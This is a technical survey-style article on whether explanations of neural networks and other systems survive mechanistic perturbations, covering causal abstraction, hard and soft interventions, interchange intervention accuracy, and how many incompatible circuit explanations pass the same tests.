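# Fragility of explanations to mechanistic perturbations: evidence from interventions on abstractions and causal models

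## What it means for an explanation to survive a change of mechanism

An explanation of a complex system is a simpler causal model offered as an account of how the system produces its behaviour. The system being explained, such as a computer chip, a neural network or a simulator, is called the target system. Engineers explain a chip in terms of logic gates, although it consists of transistors and voltages. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks, explain a network's answers with a short algorithm or a small group of components, although the network consists of millions or billions of numerical weights.

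The easiest way to check an explanation is to give it and the target system the same ordinary inputs and compare the outputs. Agreement, called behavioural match, is weak evidence about how the system works because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, a problem modellers call equifinality. A harder test is to change a mechanism in the system or in the explanation and check whether the two still agree. If they agree on ordinary inputs but not after such a change, the explanation has captured the system's behaviour but not its causes.

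### Mechanisms, interventions and the map

The vocabulary for these checks comes from the theory of causal models. In a causal model, each variable has a mechanism, which is the function that determines its value from the values of its direct causes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a small logic circuit. The circuit has four binary inputs, A1 to A4, and three XNOR gates, each of which outputs 1 when its two inputs agree and 0 when they differ. B1 compares A1 with A2, B2 compares A3 with A4, and the output C compares B1 with B2.

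A hard intervention fixes a variable to a chosen value regardless of its causes. On the input (0, 0, 1, 0), the circuit computes B1 = 1 and B2 = 0, so C = 0. Holding B2 at 1 changes C to 1, and A3 and A4 no longer have any effect. A soft intervention replaces the variable's mechanism with another one, which may still depend on its causes. For example, B2 could become an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. AND and XNOR disagree only when A3 and A4 are both 0, so the altered circuit gives the same output as the original on 12 of the 16 possible inputs, and testing only those 12 would not reveal the change.

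*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the formal definitions, in which a hard intervention is a soft one whose new mechanism is a constant. It also defines a more general operation, the interventional, in which the new mechanism can depend on the old. For example, if a variable Y is true when X exceeds 5, replacing that rule with "true when X is at most 5" is a soft intervention, and repeating it changes nothing further. Negating whatever rule Y currently has is an interventional. The first negation has the same effect as the soft intervention, but the second restores the original rule.

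All of these count as mechanistic perturbations when they act on something other than the inputs. Changing only a model's inputs is also formally an intervention, because it fixes variables that have no causes inside the model, but it leaves every mechanism of interest unchanged.

An explanation E usually has fewer variables than its target system M, so comparing the two requires a map τ (tau) that assigns parts and states of M to variables and values of E. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a neural network with thirteen variables that implements the XNOR circuit. Their map assigns the first two hidden units jointly to the variable B1, which is 1 when the two units have equal values and 0 otherwise. One unit computes x1 − x2 and the other x2 − x1, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. Inputs of 1 and 0 produce hidden values of 1 and 0, so B1 = 0. Inputs of 1 and 1 produce two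 zeros, so B1 = 1.

Nothing in the circuit corresponds to the network's second hidden layer. The layer matters to the output, since the signal passes through it, but the circuit describes the computation at a level where that step needs no mention. Many explanations instead leave parts out because they supposedly play no role in the behaviour. Researchers can test this claim by perturbing those parts and watching for an effect.

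With these pieces in place, the basic idea of causal abstraction fits on one line:

τ(Run(M[i])) = Run(E[ω(i)])

Here i is an intervention on the target system and M[i] is the system after that intervention. Run gives the values the variables then take, and ω(i) (omega) is the corresponding intervention on the explanation. The left side is the result of intervening on the system, letting it run, and translating the resulting values into the explanation's terms. The right side is the result of translating the intervention first, then running the explanation. E is a causal abstraction of M when both sides give the same values for every intervention in the chosen set. Mathematicians say a diagram commutes when its different routes give the same result, hence the name commuting condition. If the set contains only changes of input, and the comparison covers only outputs, the condition reduces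 to behavioural match.

### A wrong explanation with perfect outputs

A three-variable case is enough to show how far the two standards can diverge. It comes from Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, who built it as one of several controlled tests alongside a benchmark of systems with known explanations. In the target system, an input x drives two variables separately:

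m = 2x + 1 and y = 3x + 2

So y does not depend on m. The faulty explanation keeps the equation for m but makes m a step on the way to y:

m = 2x + 1 and y = 1.5m + 0.5

Substituting the first equation into the second gives 1.5(2x + 1) + 0.5 = 3x + 2, so the explanation gives the right output for every x. It also gives the right value of m for every x. Its only error is the arrow from m to y, so m is a spurious mediator. The comparison at x = 1 follows, with the map matching variables of the same name.

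| Change made to both models | m | y in the target system | y in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Hard intervention: m set to 7 | 7 | 5 | 11 |
| Soft intervention: m = 4x + 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

The last row adds a soft intervention to the published example. In both altered rows the system still gives 5 because m has no effect on y, but in the explanation, changing m changes y. For a hard intervention, the size of the error is 1.5 times the distance between the value forced on m and its natural value, 2x + 1. The error is zero exactly when the intervention sets m to its natural value. Since m always has that value in ordinary data, no amount of such data would expose the mistake.

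The system also produces m = 7 without intervention when x = 3, where y is 11. We can therefore run the test by copying m from a run with x = 3 into a run with x = 1, which is called an interchange intervention. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define the corresponding score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), as the share of these swaps after which the system's output matches the explanation's prediction. If x can be 1, 2 or 3, there are nine ordered pairs of inputs, and the faulty explanation is right only for the three pairs in which both inputs are the same. Its IIA is therefore one third, even though its accuracy on ordinary inputs is 100%.

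The commuting condition does not specify which interventions belong in the set, and requiring all of them may be too strict. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) addresses this problem for a method that decomposes a language model's parameters into components. The method tests a decomposition with an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination of ablations (removals of components). If the decomposition is not robust enough to such attacks, explanations of separate parts do not add up to an explanation of the whole. But the paper argues that too strict a requirement can exclude decompositions that seem perfectly valid, because the adversary can exploit random interference in circuitry that the computation does not use. It suggests requiring robustness to the ablations that someone might realistically perform, and presents this as a reasonable approach but not a full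 answer. Whether some explanations survive then depends on their intended use. The spurious mediator fails even this weaker test, because a single swap between two ordinary inputs is enough to refute it.

### Four things a study can perturb

Studies of fragility differ in what they change, and their results are hard to compare until that is clear.

Some studies change the target system, for example by editing a network's weights or rewiring a simulator, and then test whether the old explanation still fits. Such a change can improve the fit. In the example above, replacing the mechanism y = 3x + 2 with y = 1.5m + 0.5 would leave the outputs on ordinary inputs unchanged but make the faulty explanation correct.

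Other perturbations change the explanation and leave the system alone. Deleting the term 1.5m from the faulty explanation leaves y = 0.5, which gives wrong outputs on ordinary inputs. Replacing the whole equation with y = 3x + 2 makes the explanation correct, but comparing ordinary outputs would not reveal the improvement. The effect of a change on ordinary outputs is therefore a poor guide to its causal importance.

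The map from the network to the circuit can be perturbed while both stay the same. In the neural network that implements the XNOR circuit, suppose an analyst reads B1 from the third and fourth hidden units, which in fact belong to B2. On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the circuit has B1 = 0, but the mistaken map returns 1 because the third and fourth units are both zero and therefore equal. The network still implements the circuit, but the claim about where B1 is in the network is false.

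Finally, a study can keep the target system fixed and change part of the procedure that finds the explanation, such as the sample of inputs, the scoring rule, or the threshold for keeping a component. If two runs produce conflicting explanations, either the procedure is unreliable or the question has more than one answer. The disagreement alone doesn't establish which explanation, if either, is right. That requires an intervention on the system.

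Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues create the invalid cases in their benchmark by perturbing the model, the map or the "validity regime", the conditions under which an explanation is supposed to hold. Changing the regime can take a good explanation outside the range where it holds without changing any mechanism, so it belongs with changes of input.

### When a changed explanation is a fault

"Fragile" sounds like a criticism, but whether it is one depends on whether the mechanism changed too.

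| | Explanation changes | Explanation stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Mechanism changes** | Working properly, if it follows the change | Fault, if the change is one the explanation should register |
| **Mechanism stays the same** | Fault, unless the two versions are equivalent | Working properly, though it may still be wrong |

If an engineer replaces the XNOR gate at B2 with an AND gate, a good explanation method should then report an AND gate. Scoring this change in the explanation as instability would penalise the method for being correct. The new explanation must also match the new mechanism, since a method that reported an OR gate would have responded to the perturbation but still been wrong.

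An explanation can also fail in the opposite way, by staying the same when the mechanism changes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux, Dirupo, Portet and Peyrard, is named after a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon, and it collects similar cases from AI. One concerns saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drove a network's output. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that these maps can still look plausible after someone has randomised the network's weights, in which case they cannot be showing what the network learned.

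However, not every change of mechanism should change the explanation. In the XNOR network, one could double the weights that feed the two hidden units behind B1 and halve the weights that lead out of them. This would change the mechanism at the level of single units, but the two units would still equal each other on exactly the same inputs, and the circuit would remain a correct description. An explanation is supposed to ignore detail below its own level, so before counting an unchanged explanation as a fault, one has to show that the perturbation altered something the explanation describes.

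The most common complaint in the interpretability literature is that explanations change even when the mechanism does not. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Dombrowski and colleagues, who constructed inputs that left a network's output the same but arbitrarily changed the attribution, the account of which input features mattered. This instability has at least two possible causes. One is estimation error, which occurs because the explanation depends on a finite sample. More data or better statistics would make the explanation more stable. The other is non-identifiability, in which several incompatible explanations satisfy the same criteria equally well. More data of the same kind does not help then, because every candidate already fits, so the researcher has to ask different questions about the system or narrow the class of admissible explanations.

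Some variation of this kind is harmless. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that recoding the variables of a causal model one-to-one into a new set yields a model that looks different but describes the same causal setup. Two analysts who arrive at such a pair of models differ only in notation.

The remaining case, in which neither the mechanism nor the explanation changes, is the least informative of the four. An analyst who records m and y in the three-variable system on ordinary inputs and fits a line through the points will get y = 1.5m + 0.5. Repeated samples will give the same line, provided that x varies within each one. The explanation is perfectly stable under repetition but has the wrong causal structure, so a report of stability cannot replace an intervention.

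### Where the phrase comes from

The expression "fragile to mechanistic perturbations" appears in appendix B.1 of the July 2026 benchmark paper by Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, in a passage on the limits of judging explanations by outputs alone. According to the passage, an explanation can be accurate while violating the target system's causal structure, but it will then be unstable when the input distribution shifts and fragile when mechanisms change. The next appendix shows this fragility algebraically, using the example of a spurious mediator. The passage itself cites three works to support the claim, and they perturb quite different things.

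Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, perturb the procedure used to find explanations. They search language models for circuits, small subnetworks responsible for a behaviour, and find that different data and analysis settings yield different circuits. The search scores each component by swapping its activation for one from another input. These swaps are interventions inside the network, but they are part of the measurement, and the network's weights stay the same across searches. The result therefore belongs in the cell of the table where the mechanism stays the same and the explanation changes. It is evidence that the method is unreliable, and has no direct bearing on what happens to an explanation when the mechanism is different.

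*Causal Operator Discovery in Partial Differential Equations via Counterfactual Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Katende, 2025) changes mechanisms within the explanation itself. The method deletes or alters terms of a fitted equation and measures how much the solution changes. If removing a term changes the solution substantially, Katende counts the term as causally relevant. Sensitivity is therefore a reason to keep the term, not a sign that the explanation is fragile, and a term whose removal makes no difference is suspect.

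The remaining citation, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, is a position paper arguing that interpretability findings are statistical inferences and need the usual safeguards, including error estimates and a comparison with chance. It proposes repeating an analysis on altered versions of the network, which is the closest it comes to perturbing a mechanism. The most drastic alteration keeps the architecture and randomises all the weights. For probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a concept from a network's internal states, comparison with a fully randomised network removed some false discoveries and substantially reduced the measured effects. Full randomisation replaces every learned mechanism at once, so it can expose an explanation that does not depend on training, but it cannot show which step of an otherwise good explanation is wrong. Block-local reinitialisation,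 which the paper also proposes as a baseline for comparing findings, resets the weights in only one part of the network and so comes closer to perturbing a particular mechanism.

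## What the theory of causal abstraction requires when mechanisms change

The usual definitions of causal abstraction test an explanation only under hard interventions, and only under those in a declared set. Both limits matter when mechanisms change. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of increasing a neural network's weights, which changes how the network computes its activations but does not fix any activation at a particular value. A definition restricted to hard interventions therefore does not cover this change. The choice of declared set can cause problems even when no mechanism changes.

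### A wrong cause that passes every test

Suppose a system has two binary inputs, X1 and X2, and the only inputs considered are (0, 0) and (1, 1). An internal variable H copies X1, and the output Y copies H, so X2 has no effect on the output. In the proposed explanation, A causes B and B causes C, with each effect copying its cause. The map correctly takes the value of B from H and the value of C from Y, but it takes the value of A from X2. The explanation therefore has the wrong input as the cause.

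| Input (X1, X2) | Change made to both models | A, B, C read from the system | A, B, C in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, 0) | H and B set to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | H and B set to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 0) | None | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The two models agree in the first three rows, which use permitted inputs, and disagree only in the last, which lies outside the declared set. Swapping an internal value between two inputs was enough to expose the spurious mediator in the previous section, but here every such swap succeeds. Soft interventions on H do not reveal the error either. If H becomes the opposite of X1 and B becomes the opposite of A, the models still agree, because X1 and X2 are always equal. The error becomes visible only when X1 and X2 differ.

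The explanation is wrong about which input the output depends on, even when the inputs are equal and every value it predicts is correct. Adding the condition "X1 = X2" makes its predictions correct without making X2 the cause.

Requiring tests on more inputs does not fully remove the difficulty, because for any explanation that holds on a limited set of inputs, one can construct a system that behaves identically on that set and differently outside it. Tests within the set therefore cannot guarantee anything beyond it without assumptions about the system.

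### Soft interventions on both levels

Massidda and colleagues extend Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern's 2019 definition of abstraction. In the extended theory, a soft intervention must replace a mechanism with one that has the same kind of output and no new causes.

An explanation may need soft interventions even if researchers apply only hard ones to the system. One of the paper's examples is a system that adds two bits and stores the result in two more: a carry bit, which is 1 when both inputs are 1, and a low bit, which is 1 when exactly one of them is. The explanation replaces the carry and low bits with a single number, the sum. Now hold the low bit at 1. The sum does not become constant. It becomes

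sum = 2 × (first input) × (second input) + 1

which is 3 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. A hard intervention on the system has turned into a soft intervention on the explanation.

The reverse can happen too. Suppose a system multiplies two integers and the explanation records only whether each is even. If someone replaces the mechanism of the second integer with one that doubles its input, the integer still varies but is always even, so the corresponding variable in the explanation is stuck at "true", as if under a hard intervention.

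Carrying the 2019 definition over to soft interventions without further changes creates an ambiguity. Take another system of integers whose explanation tracks only whether each is even, and suppose that X1 and X2 are never both odd. An intervention makes a third integer, X3, equal to X1 + X2. There are two candidates for the corresponding change in the explanation:

- X3 is even when X1 and X2 are both even or both odd.
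- X3 is even only when X1 and X2 are both even.

The first rule is correct for sums. The two rules differ only when X1 and X2 are both odd, which never happens, so either satisfies the definition. They are the XNOR and AND gates from the previous section.

To remove the ambiguity, Massidda and colleagues require the two models to agree on their final states and each mechanism to give matching results from every combination of values, including combinations the system never produces. When X1 and X2 are both set to 1, their sum is 2. The first rule correctly makes the sum even and the second makes it odd, so only the first meets this requirement. Massidda and colleagues prove that under this stricter definition, called soft abstraction, each intervention on the system corresponds to exactly one intervention on the explanation.

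If each variable in the explanation has its own group of variables in the system, the new mechanism also has a formula. It translates the explanation's values into values of the system, applies the altered mechanism there, and translates the result back. For the adder, it gives the equation above.

The stricter definition also rules out the wrong map in the two-input puzzle. Suppose we treat X1 and X2 as variables inside the model that copy a common source. Soft abstraction then requires testing the mechanism of H at X1 = 1 and X2 = 0, a combination the source never produces. H becomes 1, but the explanation gives B = 0 because it takes the value of its cause from X2.

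The drawback of this extra power is that the definition can reject an explanation because of a combination that no realistic change would produce. The same concern applies to the adversarial ablations in the previous section.

### Matching each mechanism, and how mechanisms respond

Soft abstraction widens the range of interventions, while *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines a stricter correspondence between the models themselves. An ordinary abstraction compares answers to queries, such as how the outputs depend on the inputs when certain variables are held fixed, and several mechanisms usually contribute to each answer. In a mechanism-level abstraction, each mechanism of the explanation must correspond to some arrangement of the system's own mechanisms.

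The commuting condition then applies to each pair. Translating the system's values and then applying the explanation's mechanism must give the same result as applying the counterpart and then translating its output. In the simplest case the values need no translation, for example when a separate small neural network implements each mechanism of the explanation.

Changes would be easier to trace if each mechanism in an abstraction corresponded to a separate part of the system. A researcher who edited one part would then only need to compare it with the altered mechanism. An ordinary abstraction does not guarantee this division. Lorenz and Tull characterise the groupings of variables for which it does, but leave open how often typical abstractions meet the condition.

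Changing one mechanism can also cause others to change. This is normal among agents that learn, because each may adopt a new strategy when the rewards or the other agents' strategies change. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) handle this in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* by giving every ordinary variable a companion variable that represents its mechanism, and by adding equations that describe how the mechanisms depend on one another. Fixing a companion variable can then amount to a soft intervention on the ordinary one.

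An explanation is a mechanized abstraction if it gives the right distribution of outcomes for every permitted setting of the mechanisms, including when nobody intervenes. It must therefore predict how the remaining mechanisms adjust, which ordinary abstraction does not require. In a strong mechanized abstraction, every mechanism setting that the explanation allows must also have an implementation in the system. The paper places fewer general restrictions on how interventions translate than Massidda and colleagues do, arguing that any further restrictions should come from the application.

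Its first example is an actor-critic system from reinforcement learning. The critic learns to predict the reward for each action, and the actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither component maximises the reward itself, but the paper proves that a model with a single reward-maximising agent is a strong mechanized abstraction of the pair. If the reward function changes, the critic's predictions change and the actor's choices follow, as the single-agent model predicts. A model that only listed the actor's current choices would match the system's ordinary behaviour equally well, but would be wrong after the change.

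The second example measures an imperfect abstraction. In a simulation, 1,000 citizens in five countries vote on how much their countries pollute. The explanation replaces the citizens with five agents, one per country. The perturbation lowers citizens' preferences for pollution, as a tax or an advocacy campaign might. A neural network learns to translate each change into a change in the countries' preferences. The baseline always predicts the unperturbed pollution levels.

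| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (voters pay for their effect on others) | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator (one random citizen decides) | 5.077 | 4.645 |

These are mean absolute errors, summed over the five countries. Treating a country as a single agent works well under the first two rules but does worse than ignoring the perturbation under the third. All the changes in preferences came from one fixed distribution, so the low errors are not evidence about other changes, such as a switch from one voting rule to another.

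### An abstraction can make a valid model invalid

So far we have assumed that everyone agrees on what counts as an intervention. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) question this assumption in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*. Interventions are operations on a model, whereas a scientist performs actions in the world, so we need a rule for which actions correspond to which interventions. They call this rule an interpretation. Given an interpretation, a causal model is interventionally valid if it correctly predicts the result of every action that counts as one of its interventions.

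An abstraction can destroy this property. Suppose a system consists of one number, which is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4 and which people can set to any of these values. The explanation represents the number as two binary digits, so that 1 becomes 00, 2 becomes 01, 3 becomes 10 and 4 becomes 11. In the explanation, the digits are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. This is a valid abstraction under the 2019 definition, because setting the number corresponds to setting both digits.

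But the abstraction fails for an intervention on the second digit alone. Setting the number to 1 does make the second digit 0, but the explanation predicts that the first digit will still be 0 or 1 with equal probability, when in fact it is always 0. The original model predicts the result of every action correctly.

A defender of the explanation could object that setting the number to 1 is really an intervention on both digits. This is reasonable here, but Jørgensen and colleagues show that the defence needs a limit. If an action counts as an intervention only when it produces the result the model predicts, then every model that fits the ordinary data is valid and no experiment can refute it. They also prove that four sensible-sounding requirements on interpretations together lead to this circular rule. One requirement is that an action must count as a given intervention whenever it produces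 the distribution the model predicts for that intervention. Another is that one action should not count as two interventions with different predicted effects. Experiments can refute a causal model only if we drop at least one of the four requirements.

Soft abstraction does not prevent the problem. The paper adds an unrelated bit to the adder and considers an action that sets this bit to 0 and holds the low bit at 1. Under the interpretation it uses, only changes that make a variable independent of its causes count as interventions. The change to the unrelated bit counts, but the change to the sum does not, because the sum still depends on the inputs. The explanation therefore predicts an average sum of 1, but the true average is 1.5.

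Interventions are easier to define for trained neural networks than for most systems. The networks' wiring is known and researchers can set individual activations directly, so there is little room for dispute at that level. Jørgensen and colleagues regard this as an exception, and it does not extend to every change people make to networks. For instance, a developer could try to make a language model more honest with several training methods, and no shared convention determines whether these are the same intervention.

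### The difficulty of separating rival explanations

Even when the interventions are clear, finding one that distinguishes between two explanations can be hard. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, study sets of causal models that all fit the same observations. They prove that the worst-case error of any method that only observes is at least half the largest disagreement between these models, where disagreement is the share of permitted interventions on which two models give different answers. Collecting more observations does not lower this bound if the combinations of values that would distinguish the models never occur.

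An intervention can settle the matter, but finding it can be hard. Deciding whether any intervention within a given distance of the observed state separates two models is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This holds even if all variables are binary, each has at most two direct causes and every change adds the same distance. The problem becomes tractable if an intervention can change at most a fixed number of variables, because a computer can then try all the combinations. If every variable can be manipulated, it is easy to find out whether two models differ at all, but finding the closest intervention that shows the difference can still be hard.

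The paper's procedure starts with a set of candidate models. It repeatedly chooses an intervention for which the remaining models predict different results, discards those that predict the wrong result, and stops when no intervention within the resource limit would distinguish the rest. If the true model was among the candidates, every remaining model makes the same predictions as the true one for all permitted interventions within that limit.

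Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this on images of three handwritten digits. The first digit determined whether to look at the left or the right digit, and the task was to say whether the selected digit was at least 5. In the training images, large digits were close to red and small ones close to green. Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers disagreed with the digits' shapes 26% of the time, because the networks had learned to use colour.

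The researchers then applied the procedure to networks built so that particular internal units matched the variables in the candidate explanations. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to certify whether a network used shape, colour or a mixture, with a total cost of 4.0, compared with a cost of 33.9 for random probing. The certificate was correct in all 1,728 runs in which the true model was among the candidates.

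The results were very different for three networks in which every candidate was wrong. According to all the candidates, a certain unit controlled whether the network used the left or the right digit, but these networks bypassed it. When the permitted interventions included changes to that unit and the cost limit was high enough, 97% of the runs ended with a false certificate. The candidates all made the same wrong prediction about the unit, so testing it would not have helped the procedure choose between them. Twenty random interventions afterwards exposed 69% of the false certificates. Agreement between surviving explanations is therefore weak evidence unless someone also tests the predictions they share.

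### Choosing the range of changes

Every result above depends on a range of permitted changes. This suggests that fragility is a fault only if an explanation breaks under a change it is meant to cover. Similarly, the philosopher James Woodward holds that a causal generalisation can be explanatory if it remains true under some range of interventions, even if it fails under others. He calls this property invariance and treats it as a matter of degree. For example, the rule that a spring stretches in proportion to its load can explain how a kitchen scale works, even though the rule fails for loads heavy enough to permanently deform the spring.

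Geiger and colleagues adopt Woodward's idea that explanations answer questions about what would happen if things were different. They argue that we can best decide what a system computes by considering generalisation and prediction. For example, a network might behave like the XNOR circuit except that it treats one pair of unequal inputs as equal. A circuit with an exception for that pair would match the network perfectly, but they suggest that the plain circuit may still be the better explanation, because it is simpler and simpler accounts may be more useful for prediction. On this view, a small failure inside the tested range does not automatically disqualify an explanation.

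The obvious objection is that people can choose the range to suit the explanation. For example, in the target system of a stylised model from Jørgensen and colleagues, a heart disease score equals twice the LDL cholesterol level minus the HDL cholesterol level, plus noise. A simpler explanation uses only total cholesterol, the sum of the two, and fits the ordinary data. It predicts that the score will rise by half as much as total cholesterol.

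If an action raises average LDL by 1, total cholesterol also rises by 1, but the score rises by 2 instead of 0.5, so the explanation is wrong. If an action instead raises LDL and HDL by 0.5 each, the score rises by 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, as predicted. Someone can therefore keep the explanation by declaring that it covers only equal changes in LDL and HDL. If the only permitted action is to observe, every model that fits the observations is valid. The choice of map offers similar freedom, since Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps, and the test can become trivial if that class is unrestricted.

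One answer is to set the range with a criterion that does not depend on the explanation. Jørgensen and colleagues consider counting only the simplest actions that carry out a given intervention. In their example, two of the three positions on the left bring a reward and one brings a penalty, so the explanation predicts that going left brings a reward two thirds of the time. This is correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick one of the three positions at random, but wrong if the simplest way is to walk to the nearest one, which brings the penalty. With an outside criterion, people have to state their choice, but they can still disagree about which criterion to use.

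Khanzadeh and colleagues similarly use a cost limit to set in advance how far from the observed state the claim extends. Random checks within that limit can then show that the claim is false.

Distributionally robust abstraction takes the range into account when choosing the map. An ordinary learning method picks the map with the smallest error on the estimated distribution of inputs and background noise. A robust method considers all distributions within a chosen distance of that estimate and picks the map with the smallest worst-case error. In the two-input puzzle, reading the cause from X1 or from X2 gives zero error as long as the inputs are always equal. Once the set includes distributions in which (1, 0) occurs, however rarely, only the map that reads X1 keeps an error of zero, so the robust method selects it. This protects against changes in inputs and noise, but only within the chosen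 distance. To cover changes in mechanisms, the set would also have to include altered versions of the system.

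## How many incompatible explanations pass the same tests

Passing a test is good evidence for an explanation only if conflicting explanations would fail it. For very small neural networks, a computer can list the candidate explanations and count how many pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each and found more than 45,000 explanations that passed, most of them incompatible with one another.

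### Counting the explanations of a small network

The network computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An explanation must specify which logic gates lead from the inputs to the output and which neurons act as those gates. Two explanations conflict if they involve different gates or place the same gates in different neurons. Researchers usually look for such explanations in one of two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both.

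One way to explain a network is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. The team ran every possible subnetwork with all other neurons and connections removed, and kept the 85 that still computed XOR without error. Then they went through each circuit layer by layer, looking for thresholds that split each neuron's activations into 0s and 1s in a way that matches some logic gate. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

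The other way is to propose an algorithm first and then look for neurons that implement it. A mapping passed only if its IIA was 100%, meaning every swap had the predicted effect. The team tried only two algorithms for XOR on this network. Both passed, with 159 different mappings in total, not counting mappings contained in larger ones.

The first count is much larger partly because its criteria are weaker, involving no interventions except removing everything outside the circuit. A second XOR network in the paper shows what these criteria miss. One of its circuits has 24 interpretations, two of which differ only in how the output depends on the two neurons before it, here called P and Q.

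| Inputs | P | Q | Output if it is "not P" | Output if it is "Q and not P" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Q affects the output only according to the second interpretation. The two interpretations disagree only when P and Q are both 0, which no input produces. This is the same ambiguity as with the two integers in the previous section that are never both odd. A swap would settle it by running the network on (0, 1), copying in the activation of Q from a run on (1, 1), and checking whether the output stays at 1. Many of the 45,543 interpretations might fail tests like this. But the 159 mappings had already passed a test based on swaps, so swaps do not remove the problem.

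Some of the conflicts are only differences in notation. Four of 56 possible formulas for XOR had perfect mappings in the second network. One was "at least one input is 1, and not both" and another was "it is not the case that both inputs are 1 or neither is". These use the same neurons with the labels 0 and 1 swapped, so they differ only by the harmless kind of recoding described earlier. But one gate in each formula could map to either of two neurons, which is a real disagreement about the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the system represents each variable.

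Méloux and colleagues also found multiple incompatible explanations in networks other than the XOR network. When they trained many networks on simple logic gates, the number of explanations that passed the same tests rose steeply with network size.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Median explanations, circuit first | Median explanations, algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

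These medians leave out networks in which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are too low because the search skipped circuits that contained most of the network.

Training a network on several gates at once lowered the number of explanations, probably because each gate could use less of the network. The decline stopped being significant after four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29, but the remaining circuits had so many more interpretations that the total number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000.

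The team also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. It was too large to search completely, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the full network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. This shifts the burden of proof to anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size, though it does not prove that large language models have the same problem.

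### Any algorithm fits if the map is unrestricted

The 159 mappings each linked variables to particular neurons. More flexible maps allow far more explanations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task.

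Such a map converts the activations of a layer into the same number of new coordinates and assigns some of them to each variable of the algorithm. To intervene on a variable, we convert the activations, replace that variable's coordinates with their values from another input, and convert everything back. A common method, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains the map so that the outputs after these swaps match the algorithm's predictions. In standard DAS, the map can only rotate the activation space.

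The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable its own coordinate and still leave at least one spare coordinate in every layer.
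- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, the second assumption almost certainly holds for untrained transformers, the type of network behind language models. The third assumption can fail in theory but seems to hold for language models in practice.

To see how the proof works, suppose a network computes XOR in some unknown way, and we want to show that it computes "not both" as an intermediate step and combines this with "at least one". The layer retains all information about the input, so the map can store the value of "not both" in one coordinate and everything else in the spare one. If we take the input (0, 1), for which "not both" is 1, and replace that value with the 0 from the input (1, 1), the algorithm predicts an output of 0.

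But no input naturally produces this combination of coordinates, so we can assign it any unused activations that lead to an output of 0. Such activations exist by the third assumption. Doing the same for every possible swap, layer by layer, produces a map that is in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and it has perfect IIA whatever the network does.

The theorem does not establish whether training would find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested this. Their first task was a version of the XNOR circuit from the first section, with vectors instead of binary inputs. When they used linear maps, the IIA for the algorithm that compares each pair separately dropped substantially in the third layer of a trained network, which suggested that the comparisons were easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map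 reached an IIA of over 80% even in an untrained network.

The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses a single variable to record whether the giver was mentioned first or second, then outputs the other name.

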